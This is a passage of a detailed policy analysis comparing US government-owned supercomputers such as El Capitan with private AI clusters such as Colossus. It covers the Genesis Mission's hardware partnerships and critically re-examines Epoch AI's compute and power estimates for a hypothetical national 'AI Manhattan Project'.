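# Government and private ownership of frontier computing power, and what it means for a government AGI project

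## El Capitan and Colossus: how government and company machines compare

Training one of the most capable AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Private companies own most of the machines that can do this. The US government also owns very large computers, but it built them for scientific research and to maintain its nuclear weapons. This division matters fairly little while companies develop AI and the government buys or regulates the product, but it becomes a practical problem if the government sets out to develop the most advanced AI itself.

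The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The Commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains", but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher bar. The commissioners unanimously approved the report containing this proposal, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024).

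The original Manhattan Project made the first atomic bombs in laboratories and factories that the government paid for and controlled. The Commission's first detailed request, by contrast, is for multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. So the proposal leaves open where the computers would come from. The government might have to commandeer private machines through legal compulsion, or it might be able to build, buy or borrow enough. The answer depends largely on how much of the necessary computing power its own machines could supply.

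### Units

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Engineers measure a training run in total FLOP and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so dividing the total by the speed gives a rough training time.

A computer's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Physics simulations often need 64 bits because rounding errors build up over many steps. AI training mostly needs only 16 or fewer, and a chip can do far more of these shorter calculations per second. El Capitan, the largest known government-owned machine that can be used for AI, has a peak speed of 2.79 exaflops (2.79 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) at the traditional 64 bits and roughly sixteen times that at 16 bits. Comparing one machine's 64-bit speed with another's 16-bit speed is misleading, and press coverage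 of "the world's fastest supercomputer" makes this mistake more likely.

Analysts also measure a machine's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed. One H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second.

### Who owns the machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest public survey of who owns AI supercomputers. The team, which included researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, searched company announcements, news reports and existing rankings. They found about 500 systems dating from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had to sit on one campus, use chips suited to AI, and have opened with at least 1% of the speed of the leading system at the time.

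In the dataset, a system counted as private if a company owned it and as public if a government body or a university did. Systems with owners from both sectors counted as mixed, as did private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. In 2019 companies owned just under 40% of the total computing performance in the dataset and public bodies owned about 60%. By 2025 companies owned about 80% and public bodies about 15%. These are worldwide shares, and the public class includes universities and foreign governments, so the US government's share must be smaller.

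The leading public machines became 1.9 times faster each year in those years, while the leading company machines became 2.7 times faster. If both rates hold, the ratio between them grows by about 40% a year, so two sectors that start level would be almost six to one apart after five years. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity also diverged, growing 1.8 times a year across all public clusters and 2.7 times a year across private ones.

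These shares are rough because the dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, and coverage varies by company. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured 43% of Meta's H100 chips, none of Apple's, and less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true company share is probably higher than 80%.

Secrecy could also skew the count in the other direction, because a survey based on public reports cannot include a classified machine that no agency has disclosed. A secret system the size of El Capitan could well escape notice. One the size of Colossus seems much less likely to, since it would need some 300 megawatts (MW) of power and a lot of visible cooling equipment, which analysts now look for in satellite images.

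Epoch AI has since replaced the dataset with one that tracks individual data centers. The new dataset generally includes US sites only if they will reach about 100 MW when complete, and El Capitan runs on about 30 MW.

Public bodies can also use computing power they do not own by renting private machines through cloud services, and many already do some of their computing that way. The shares above measure only what governments could use without needing anyone else's permission.

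### The machines side by side

The Energy Department owns the Summit and Frontier machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Colossus is the Memphis data center of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. Colossus 2 is its larger successor, also in Memphis.

| Machine | Owner | Main purpose | Chips | 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Power | Hardware cost |
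|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit (leader in 2019) | Energy Department | Open science | 27,648 Nvidia V100 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 13 MW | $200 million |
| Frontier (leader in 2022) | Energy Department | Open science | about 38,000 AMD MI250X | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 40 MW | $600 million |
| El Capitan (2024) | Energy Department | Nuclear stockpile simulation | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 30 MW | $600 million |
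| Colossus (March 2025) | xAI | Training AI models | 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| Colossus 2 (mid-2026) | SpaceXAI | Training and running AI models | about 440,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |

The figures for Summit, Frontier and Colossus come from Pilz and colleagues. A footnote in their paper gives Summit ten times the speed shown here, but only the lower number fits their finding that Colossus was over 50 times faster. El Capitan's chip count comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems*, its power use from Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) and its cost from Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). The Colossus 2 row uses figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

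The figures in the power column are not all directly comparable, because Epoch AI leaves out cooling for Colossus 2, while Pilz and colleagues include it for Colossus. The cost column is also rough, as Pilz and colleagues expect their estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost 90% of the time.

Government machines led AI supercomputing until recently. Summit was the fastest known AI supercomputer in 2019, and Frontier still held first place in mid-2023. El Capitan never led in AI, though in November 2024 it took first place on the Top500, which ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, with a measured 1.742 exaflops. Colossus had opened two months earlier with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. El Capitan has about 44,000, so it had less than half the speed of Colossus for AI work. Colossus was not on the Top500, and companies have little reason to enter their machines,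 because the test ties up a machine that could be earning money.

Colossus then doubled in size, and by March 2025 El Capitan had 22% of its speed. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 can do 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second at 8 bits. Its chips run half as fast at 16 bits, which gives 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and El Capitan has 4% of that speed. This will fall to about 2.4% when the third building opens, which Epoch AI expects in early 2027.

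This comparison somewhat overstates Colossus 2's advantage. Anthropic and the software company Cursor use the site alongside its owner, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that a whole data center may not serve a single training run. Yet the first cluster to open there, with 110,000 chips, alone provides 278,000 H100-equivalents, or six times El Capitan's computing power. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Even an error of that size in the compute figure would leave El Capitan with only 3% to 6% of Colossus 2's computing power.

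Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center in the world by computing capacity, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, but it is not an outlier. An Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic has slightly more electrical power. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest site will grow many times over during the several years it takes to plan and install a public machine.

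### How long El Capitan would need

Percentages do not say whether a machine is big enough for a given job. Grok 3, the model that xAI trained on Colossus, was among the largest known training runs in early 2025, and outside estimates put it at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No machine sustains its peak speed during training, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Pilz and colleagues assume that a run achieves 40% of peak, a share known as utilisation. For El Capitan the sum is then:

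4 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 265 days.

On the same assumption, the full Colossus would need 58 days and Colossus 2 between ten and eleven days. El Capitan could in theory train a model like Grok 3, but it would take nearly nine months and would have to stop all its other work, which is simulating the country's nuclear weapons.

Even that comparison favors El Capitan, because a lab needs compute for more than the final training run. Researchers first test designs at smaller scale, and many of those tests fail. El Capitan would lack the spare capacity that the largest company machines have had for this work. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 those machines consistently had about ten times the speed needed for the largest training runs, not counting experiments.

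Grok 3 is also an outdated comparison. Compute for the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that pace has held since early 2025, a frontier run in late 2026 needs eleven to seventeen times as much compute as Grok 3 and would take El Capitan eight to twelve years. Growth may have been slower than this extrapolation assumes, but it would have to be much slower for El Capitan to finish such a run in a practical amount of time.

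### Language models on Frontier

The 40% figure is doubtful for a government machine. The closest thing to a test is the utilisation that several research teams reached when they trained language models on Frontier. Each of Frontier's AMD chips has two halves that software treats as separate processors, which gives the machine roughly 76,000 processors in total.

The early results were respectable. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) reports 38% of peak speed for a model with 22 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), 36% for one with 175 billion and 32% for one with a trillion. The trillion-parameter run lasted ten iterations, which was long enough to measure the machine's speed but far too short to produce a working model.

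Utilisation on Frontier was lower in a run that used more of the machine. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports 22% for a 320-billion-parameter model spread over 32,768 processors, more than two fifths of Frontier. It cites 28% for FORGE, a set of language models for scientific work that another team trained on a smaller part of the machine. It also cites 36% for a 530-billion-parameter model on 3,360 chips of Selene, a cluster that Nvidia designed for AI. These runs used different software and models, so scale may not be the only reason for the differences.

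The network is one likely cause. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) describes Frontier's network bandwidth as limited compared with that of AI-oriented machines such as Selene. The researchers, who were training a model for materials science, therefore processed more text between updates so that the chips exchanged results less often.

One team did train a language model to completion on Frontier, in December 2024. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports that the run used 4,096 of the machine's processors at 52 to 64 trillion FLOP/s each, or 27–33% of the nominal 192 trillion. The team had to write its own code to get around a fault in how the AMD chips communicated, and had to split the run into 21 segments of up to 12 hours because Frontier's scheduler shares the machine among many projects. The team believed it might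 be the largest completed language-model run on AMD chips up to then, by number of processors. At 64 trillion FLOP/s per processor for the full 252 hours, the run would have used at most 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/1,700 of Grok 3's training compute.

El Capitan has newer chips than Frontier, but it comes from the same manufacturers and was also built for simulation. The Grok 3 training run would take about 330 days on El Capitan at 32% utilisation, or about 480 days at 22%. A determined project could probably shorten these times. Pilz and colleagues estimate that upgrading an inadequate network costs 10–20% of the price of the whole machine, or $60 million to $120 million for El Capitan. Software may be the harder problem. They cite an assessment by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X, a sibling of El Capitan's chip, was less useful for large-scale training than the H100 despite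 its higher peak speed.

### Why the government's machines are smaller

El Capitan and Colossus differ partly because they serve different purposes. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and launched a programme in 1995 to keep its weapons reliable without them, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan*. El Capitan was built to simulate nuclear weapons in place of those tests, and these simulations need 64-bit arithmetic. That purpose explains why the government values 64-bit speed, why the machine sits in a secure facility, and why nobody tuned its network for language models.

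El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed because it has 22% as many chips. Dividing El Capitan's speed by its chip count gives about 9.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, practically the same as an H100. The government bought fewer chips for financial reasons.

Frontier and El Capitan, at $600 million each, are the most expensive government machines in the survey, and Colossus cost more than ten times as much as either. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to revenue. A company that builds a larger cluster can train a better model, which attracts customers and investors, who pay for the next cluster. Serving those customers takes more machines, so the big technology companies build dozens of them. Weapons simulations and climate models bring in no revenue. Public laboratories depend on budgets that have grown slowly, and they divide each machine among scientists from many fields.

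In 2025 the Livermore laboratory commissioned Matrix, a cluster of 112 H100 chips that it bought for general scientific computing and AI work. Colossus had 200,000 chips that year. The Energy Department plans to add newer machines, supplied jointly with companies, through its Genesis Mission.

The government seems to have got a good price for El Capitan. By the figures in the table, it delivers about two and a half times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as Colossus. Some of that gap may be error in the Colossus estimate, but national laboratories do get unusual discounts. Pilz and colleagues cite trade reports that Oak Ridge paid close to half price for Summit's chips, and that industry buyers have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times what the laboratories pay. A chipmaker might not offer such terms on an order of several hundred thousand chips when companies are waiting to buy every one it can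 make. At the estimated cost of Colossus 2, a government machine would cost as much as sixty El Capitans.

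## The Genesis Mission: government research on hardware supplied with companies

The Energy Department is getting most of its new AI hardware through agreements with the companies that make chips and run data centers. The agreements are part of the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, so the programme gives a fair idea of how much computing power the government can get without commandeering any.

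The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). To do this, the Department of Energy plans to connect its supercomputers, experimental facilities, datasets and AI models in a single platform (*The Genesis Mission*, 2025). The executive order names six priority fields: manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who used to work in government computing and now works in the AI infrastructure business, reads that list as implicitly demoting basic science.

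None of this amounts to a government AGI project. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists challenges such as making power grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and digitising eight decades of nuclear research. Its first call for proposals offered teams $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, or $6 million to $15 million over three years, which would not pay for a frontier training run. One of the groups building the platform's software is called "AI Self Improvement", but its job is to make reusable components for the scientists.

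### Machines the department buys

El Capitan came to Livermore by the traditional method, in which the department pays for a machine out of its budget, owns it, and decides who may use it. The department is acquiring Mission and Vision, two machines planned for Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, the same way. The manufacturer HPE will build both with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia says Mission will run classified work for the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Vision will be used for open science, including work on AI models.

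Mission and Vision are both small by the standards of AI companies. TechDefused's *Nvidia pushes agentic AI into supercomputing with Vera Rubin* lists 2,160 Rubin chips for Mission and 1,298 for Vision. Even if each chip did the work of ten H100s, the two together would be slower than El Capitan for AI. They also won't be fully deployed until 2027 and 2028, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

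Mission would give an AGI project a machine that is already meant for secret work and under the government's sole control, which the other arrangements mostly lack.

### Machines built with vendors

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said that the government will not design or build "the new biggest machines", according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*. The Energy Department now shares the costs and computing time of its larger systems with suppliers.

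Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the first of these to open. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux for the department, says it has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X chips and a peak of 20 exaflops at 8 bits. At 16 bits the peak should be about half that, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a quarter of El Capitan's speed and about 1% of Colossus 2's.

The laboratory's director said that Lux would be three times as powerful for AI as current supercomputers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*. For Frontier, which is in the same building, this is true only if Lux's speed at 4-bit precision is compared with Frontier's at 16-bit. Lux is slower than Frontier when both run at 16-bit.

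Accounts of who paid for Lux differ. Tom's Hardware wrote in 2025 that the companies would pay for the hardware and software while the laboratory hosted the machine. The Oak Ridge facility describes AMD as "co-investing" with the department. Lockwood understands that AMD buys computing time from the laboratory at roughly what it costs to provide. It is therefore unclear who legally owns the chips, but the division of their time is clear. Half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node here has eight chips) go to the Genesis Mission. AMD uses the other half for its own development and testing, and offers part of it to paying partners from government or industry.

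The Genesis half of Lux is equivalent to 1,600 chips running all year. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about eight years to train a model like Grok 3. An AGI project could ask for the whole machine, but paying partners can sign up for up to five years, so the department might have to break or buy out their contracts. Lux has the same security controls as Frontier, which permit export-controlled data but are not the controls used for a classified system.

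The department announced Lux in October 2025 and promised it within six months. It took about thirteen, which is still fairly quick for a public machine. Lux was under construction in July 2026, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, and it entered the Top500 in 14th place on November 16. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported it live four days later.

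The Department of Energy plans two much larger systems at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, with Nvidia and Oracle as partners. Equinox will have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Each Blackwell chip in the first cluster at Colossus 2 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. At that rate, Solstice would have around 250,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times as many as El Capitan and somewhat more than Colossus had in March 2025.

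Solstice is the only machine in the programme that could train a large model in a reasonable time. Training Grok 3 would take it about 46 days at 40% utilisation. If training compute has kept growing at its earlier pace, a frontier run of late 2026 would take it 17 to 26 months. Solstice would therefore give the government roughly the computing power that the leading company had in early 2025, if the government could use all of it.

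That is a major caveat, because little about Solstice has been publicly confirmed. Lockwood finds it unclear who is paying for it and where it will be located. The location matters because, if Solstice used as much power per chip as Colossus 2, it would draw over 200 MW, about seven times as much as El Capitan. Lockwood thinks Equinox will be an Oracle "dedicated region", in which Oracle installs and runs its own cloud equipment inside a customer's building. If he is right, the government would host the chips without owning them.

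Delivery at Argonne has also slipped. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, but in July 2026 the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page described both Argonne systems as "still in early stages of development". Lux was the first Genesis machine to open, in November.

| New machine | Laboratory | AI chips | How the department gets it | Status |
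|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 4,000+ AMD MI355X | Partnership with AMD | Running since November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | In early development in July 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | In early development in July 2026 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | 2,160 Nvidia Rubin | Purchase | Full deployment due 2027–28 |
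| Vision | Los Alamos | 1,298 Nvidia Rubin | Purchase | Full deployment due 2027–28 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430 | Deal with AMD and HPE | Delivery due 2028, operation 2029 |

Until more of these open, Genesis researchers rely largely on machines that predate the programme. Argonne National Laboratory lists two older supercomputers, Aurora and Polaris, as supporting the mission now, along with a service that lets scientists use language models running on the laboratory's own hardware.

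### Private data centers on federal land

In the largest project by far, the government supplies mainly the land. The Energy Department owns a disused uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and in July 2026 it chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a $100 billion data center complex there. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) gives the planned size as 1.8 gigawatts, almost twice the power of Colossus 2. The energy company NextEra will build and own a gas and battery plant to power the complex.

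Private investors pay for all this, and Brookfield or its tenants would presumably own the chips and choose who uses them. ABC News does not mention the department getting any share of the computing power. The benefits the department cites are jobs, investment and help with a cleanup that it expects to last until 2065. It expects construction to finish in 2031, but state regulators must first approve the power agreement.

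Paducah therefore adds to the country's computing power but not to the government's. As a landlord, though, the department has some bargaining power, and it could ask for reserved computing time, or priority in an emergency, as a condition of a lease. It has had several chances to do so. It announced a similar project in Ohio in March 2026, and in July it picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. Terms agreed before construction would be much easier to enforce than demands made after a data center is finished and full of other customers.

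### Donated credits and cloud access

Scientists can get AI computing most quickly by using a company's existing machines. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium. Nvidia promised $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Credits work like prepaid vouchers that let approved researchers run jobs on hardware the company keeps. Oracle's agreement at Argonne likewise gives the department's researchers cloud access while they wait for the new machines.

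This would be of limited use to an AGI project. The $2.4 billion is about a third of what the original Colossus cost, and some of it pays for software instead of computing time. Companies probably also count credits at the price they charge customers, which is more than the computing costs them.

Donors usually divide the cloud credits into small grants. Microsoft is giving $40 million in credits over three years, along with $20 million of engineering and other support. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) calls this a drop in the bucket. Small grants are adequate for several hundred research teams, but a company would have to turn away its own customers to lend a cluster big enough for a frontier training run.

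### The money side by side

In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the mission, as Burt reports. The largest US technology companies are making about $670 billion of capital investments in 2026, or more than $5 billion every three days.

The sums are not strictly comparable. The federal figure consists of commitments that may run for several years, and it covers research as well as machines. The companies' figure is for a single year and includes buildings, power equipment, sites abroad and, for Amazon, warehouses. Much of the $2.4 billion in credits is for the use of hardware that the companies have already bought, which is partly counted in their capital spending.

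But no such adjustment closes a gap of more than a hundredfold. If the government spent the entire $5 billion on hardware, it could buy about a seventh of Colossus 2 at that site's estimated cost. Some of the money may not be new. Zhang cites reports that the department is diverting funds from its other research to Genesis, though Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes this.

### Should the government build its own?

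Wright treats partnership with companies as a sensible division of labor, but others see it as a weakness. In 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, proposed "public AI", in which the government would own and operate cloud infrastructure, data and models. Lockwood replied in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the public sector cannot build a parallel version of what the whole AI industry has made.

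His main objection is about staffing. Competitive salaries for AI experts would exceed the president's, and he thinks slow, consensus-driven agencies would struggle to keep such staff even if they could pay them. A government data center might also sit idle for weeks when Congress fails to pass a budget, which no company would tolerate. He also doubts the machines, and would like to see a leading government supercomputer train a trillion-parameter model to completion instead of for a few steps, as in the ten-iteration test on Frontier.

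The Vanderbilt paper argues for public AI because relying on contractors limits the government's control. A contractor might withhold a critical service because its leaders disagree with government policy, and an agency that depends on one supplier has no fallback if that supplier fails. The paper also argues that officials with technical experience would be better at judging companies' bids, and that publicly accountable staff in a classified facility should be the first to handle a dangerously capable system. Under its proposal, public AI would exist alongside the private industry, not replace it.

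Lockwood answers that he knows of no major technology firm that has withheld a service in this way. That is weak reassurance for an AGI project, where a single refusal at the wrong time could matter a great deal. He also says that frontier labs guard their facilities at least as well as the government guards its classified ones. This is hard to check from outside, and he has a professional interest in the industry he defends.

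His point about staff seems to me the stronger one, and it counts against commandeering as much as against building, since a government that seized Colossus 2 would still need engineers who could run it. The two sides disagree less about hardware than they seem to, because Lockwood cites the Energy Department's supercomputers as a success, and the department owns many of those. Someone can accept that the government should not try to make its own chips and still want it to own more of them.

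### A private power plant in court

The government already treats at least one company's AI site as a matter of national security. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over the power plant that serves its data center near Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis, alleging violations of the Clean Air Act. In a motion of September 1, 2026, federal lawyers argued that closing the plant would harm AI work "that supports the Department of War's military operations" (quoted in Moltzen, 2026, *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*). The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.

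It is unusual for government lawyers to ask to intervene in a pollution case on a company's side, partly on the grounds that the military benefits from computers the government does not own. However, lawyers trying to join a case have an incentive to stress what is at stake, and the quoted passage does not identify the operations or how much computing they use.

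## Epoch AI's estimate of a pooled national project

The Genesis Mission leaves the companies in control of their largest clusters. A more ambitious government could combine those clusters under one organisation and use them to train a single model. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3.

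Berg and Ho asked in Epoch AI's newsletter what an "AI Manhattan Project" could do, partly in response to the US-China Commission's proposal. They did not recommend or predict such a project. They defined it as one that the US government starts, that consolidates private computing power, and that spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. They assumed ample money and political support, and did not specify how far the project would rely on companies.

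### What Apollo's budget would buy

The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today. Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the Apollo figure for three years running, and their calculation goes like this:

| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 0.8% of US GDP | $244 billion |
| Part spent on hardware | × 0.8 | $195 billion |
| 16-bit speed bought in the first year | × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar | 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
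| Three years of buying, with 30% more speed per dollar each year | × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| 100 days of training | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Utilisation | × 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Training at 8 bits instead of 16 | × 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The price in the third row works out at about $45,000 per H100. Epoch AI lists the chip alone at $25,000, so the difference presumably covers servers and networking. Over three years the government would get about 17 million H100-equivalents. More than two fifths of that capacity would come from the last year's purchases, because chips keep improving, so late deliveries would greatly reduce the project's computing power. Training at 16 bits, or spending only at the Manhattan Project's rate, would halve the result.

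### What pooling would give

Berg and Ho also reach a figure of this size without government spending, by adding up the chips that companies were going to buy anyway. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue and the US share of world AI compute that US AI hardware was worth $99 billion in mid-2025, after depreciation. They then extend the sales trend, which adds about $230 billion a year and brings the total to 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

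They give the result of using all these chips for 100 days as 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹. The lower number is the right one on their own assumptions:

27 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Getting to 3 × 10²⁹ would take a utilisation of about 64%, which is far above anything they assume elsewhere.

The difference affects Epoch's claim that a national project would put the country about two years ahead of schedule. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 3's level in February 2025, it reaches 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2029, two years after the project would. It reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that summer, so a project of that size would have a lead of about 19 months. A project of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a level reached that spring, would have a lead of 15 months. With fivefold annual growth, the lead at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP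 is only a year.

Berg and Ho also claim, more modestly, that pooling alone would give the project four to five times as much compute as the largest existing project, which is worth about a year of growth. This gain depends entirely on private hardware and assumes that the project would keep most of its compute for other work, as labs do now. The two-year figure also assumes Apollo-scale investment, and that every chip is used for one training run for 100 days. Part of the second year therefore comes from giving up all other uses of the chips rather than from the extra money.

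In principle, the government could get the part of the gain that comes from spending by buying chips on the open market. But Berg and Ho note that $244 billion a year is roughly what US companies were on course to pay Nvidia. Unless chipmakers could expand production quickly, a government order of that size would mostly take chips that companies would otherwise have bought. Unlike in a seizure, companies would keep their working data centers, but they would lose much of their future chip supply.

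### The power estimate is too low

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They start from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10.2 kilowatts, and add 10% for cooling and other overheads. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need 38 GW. They then assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and list a utilisation of 0.4 among the power assumptions.

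That last factor, 0.4, seems to be a mistake, because a chip that is waiting for data still draws a lot of power. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, and the supply has to cover the peaks too. The estimate of 7.4 GW depends on this factor. Three years of 40% annual improvements make a chip 2.7 times as efficient, so even if every chip were of the newest kind, the project would need about 14 GW. Without the factor, the estimate becomes 18.5 GW.

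Other figures also point well above 7.4 GW:

| Basis | H100-equivalents | Power | Power for 27 million at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues' projection for 2030 | 20 million | 9 GW | 12 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues' projection for 2028 | 3 million | 2 GW | 18 GW |
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.9 GW | 30 GW |
| All AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 | 20 million | 30 GW | 40 GW |

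The projections by Pilz and colleagues are the closest match because they allow for better chips. Even the chips Pilz and colleagues expect in 2030 would need 12 GW. The last two rows come from Epoch AI and describe older hardware, so they overstate how much power a project in 2027 would use.

The correction weakens Berg and Ho's conclusion that power would not be a bottleneck. They note that energy companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, which would cover a 7.4 GW site but less than half of an 18.5 GW one. They also suggest expanding a planned site at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and supplying it with electricity requisitioned from nearby plants. A 7.4 GW site would take under 3% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, while an 18.5 GW site would take about 10% or 29%. The power equipment would still cost little compared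 with the chips, perhaps $20 billion by their estimate, but the project would need far more of it in one place.

All this applies to a project on a single site, which Berg and Ho chose as the hardest case. A project that left the chips in place and linked the data centers could use their existing power supplies.

### The estimate in 2026

Nobody has started such a project, but the private build-out has moved faster than Berg and Ho expected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running. World capacity has since grown about 2.6 times in a year, and 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. On those figures, companies will have bought about 52 million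 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with about 37 million of them in the United States. Installation takes one or two quarters, so perhaps 24 to 30 million are running there now, which is about what Berg and Ho projected for a year later.

A count from July is higher still. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI data on more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the world's deployed compute. This implies a total of 44 million worldwide, but the growth rate above would give only about 32 million sold by then. Some of the sites were still under construction, which may explain part of the difference.

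These totals use a slightly different unit from the earlier comparisons of El Capitan and Colossus. Epoch AI now defines an H100-equivalent by a chip's peak speed at 8 bits, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. The change doesn't affect the totals for Nvidia's recent chips, which all run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. But some older chips run no faster at 8 bits, so they count for half as much as before. Frontier, for example, is worth about 14,600 H100-equivalents at 16 bits but about half that at 8.

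An Apollo-sized budget would also be smaller relative to private spending than it was in 2025. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, nearly double Apollo's peak share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026) forecasts that the 14 largest listed data center operators will spend close to $750 billion this year. A government with $244 billion would be a very large customer, but it could no longer match the whole private sector, and it would depend more on pooling than Berg and Ho's calculation suggests.

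### Whose chips the government would be pooling

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Three frontier labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used only 20–30% of the compute then running, and OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of what they used.

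| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
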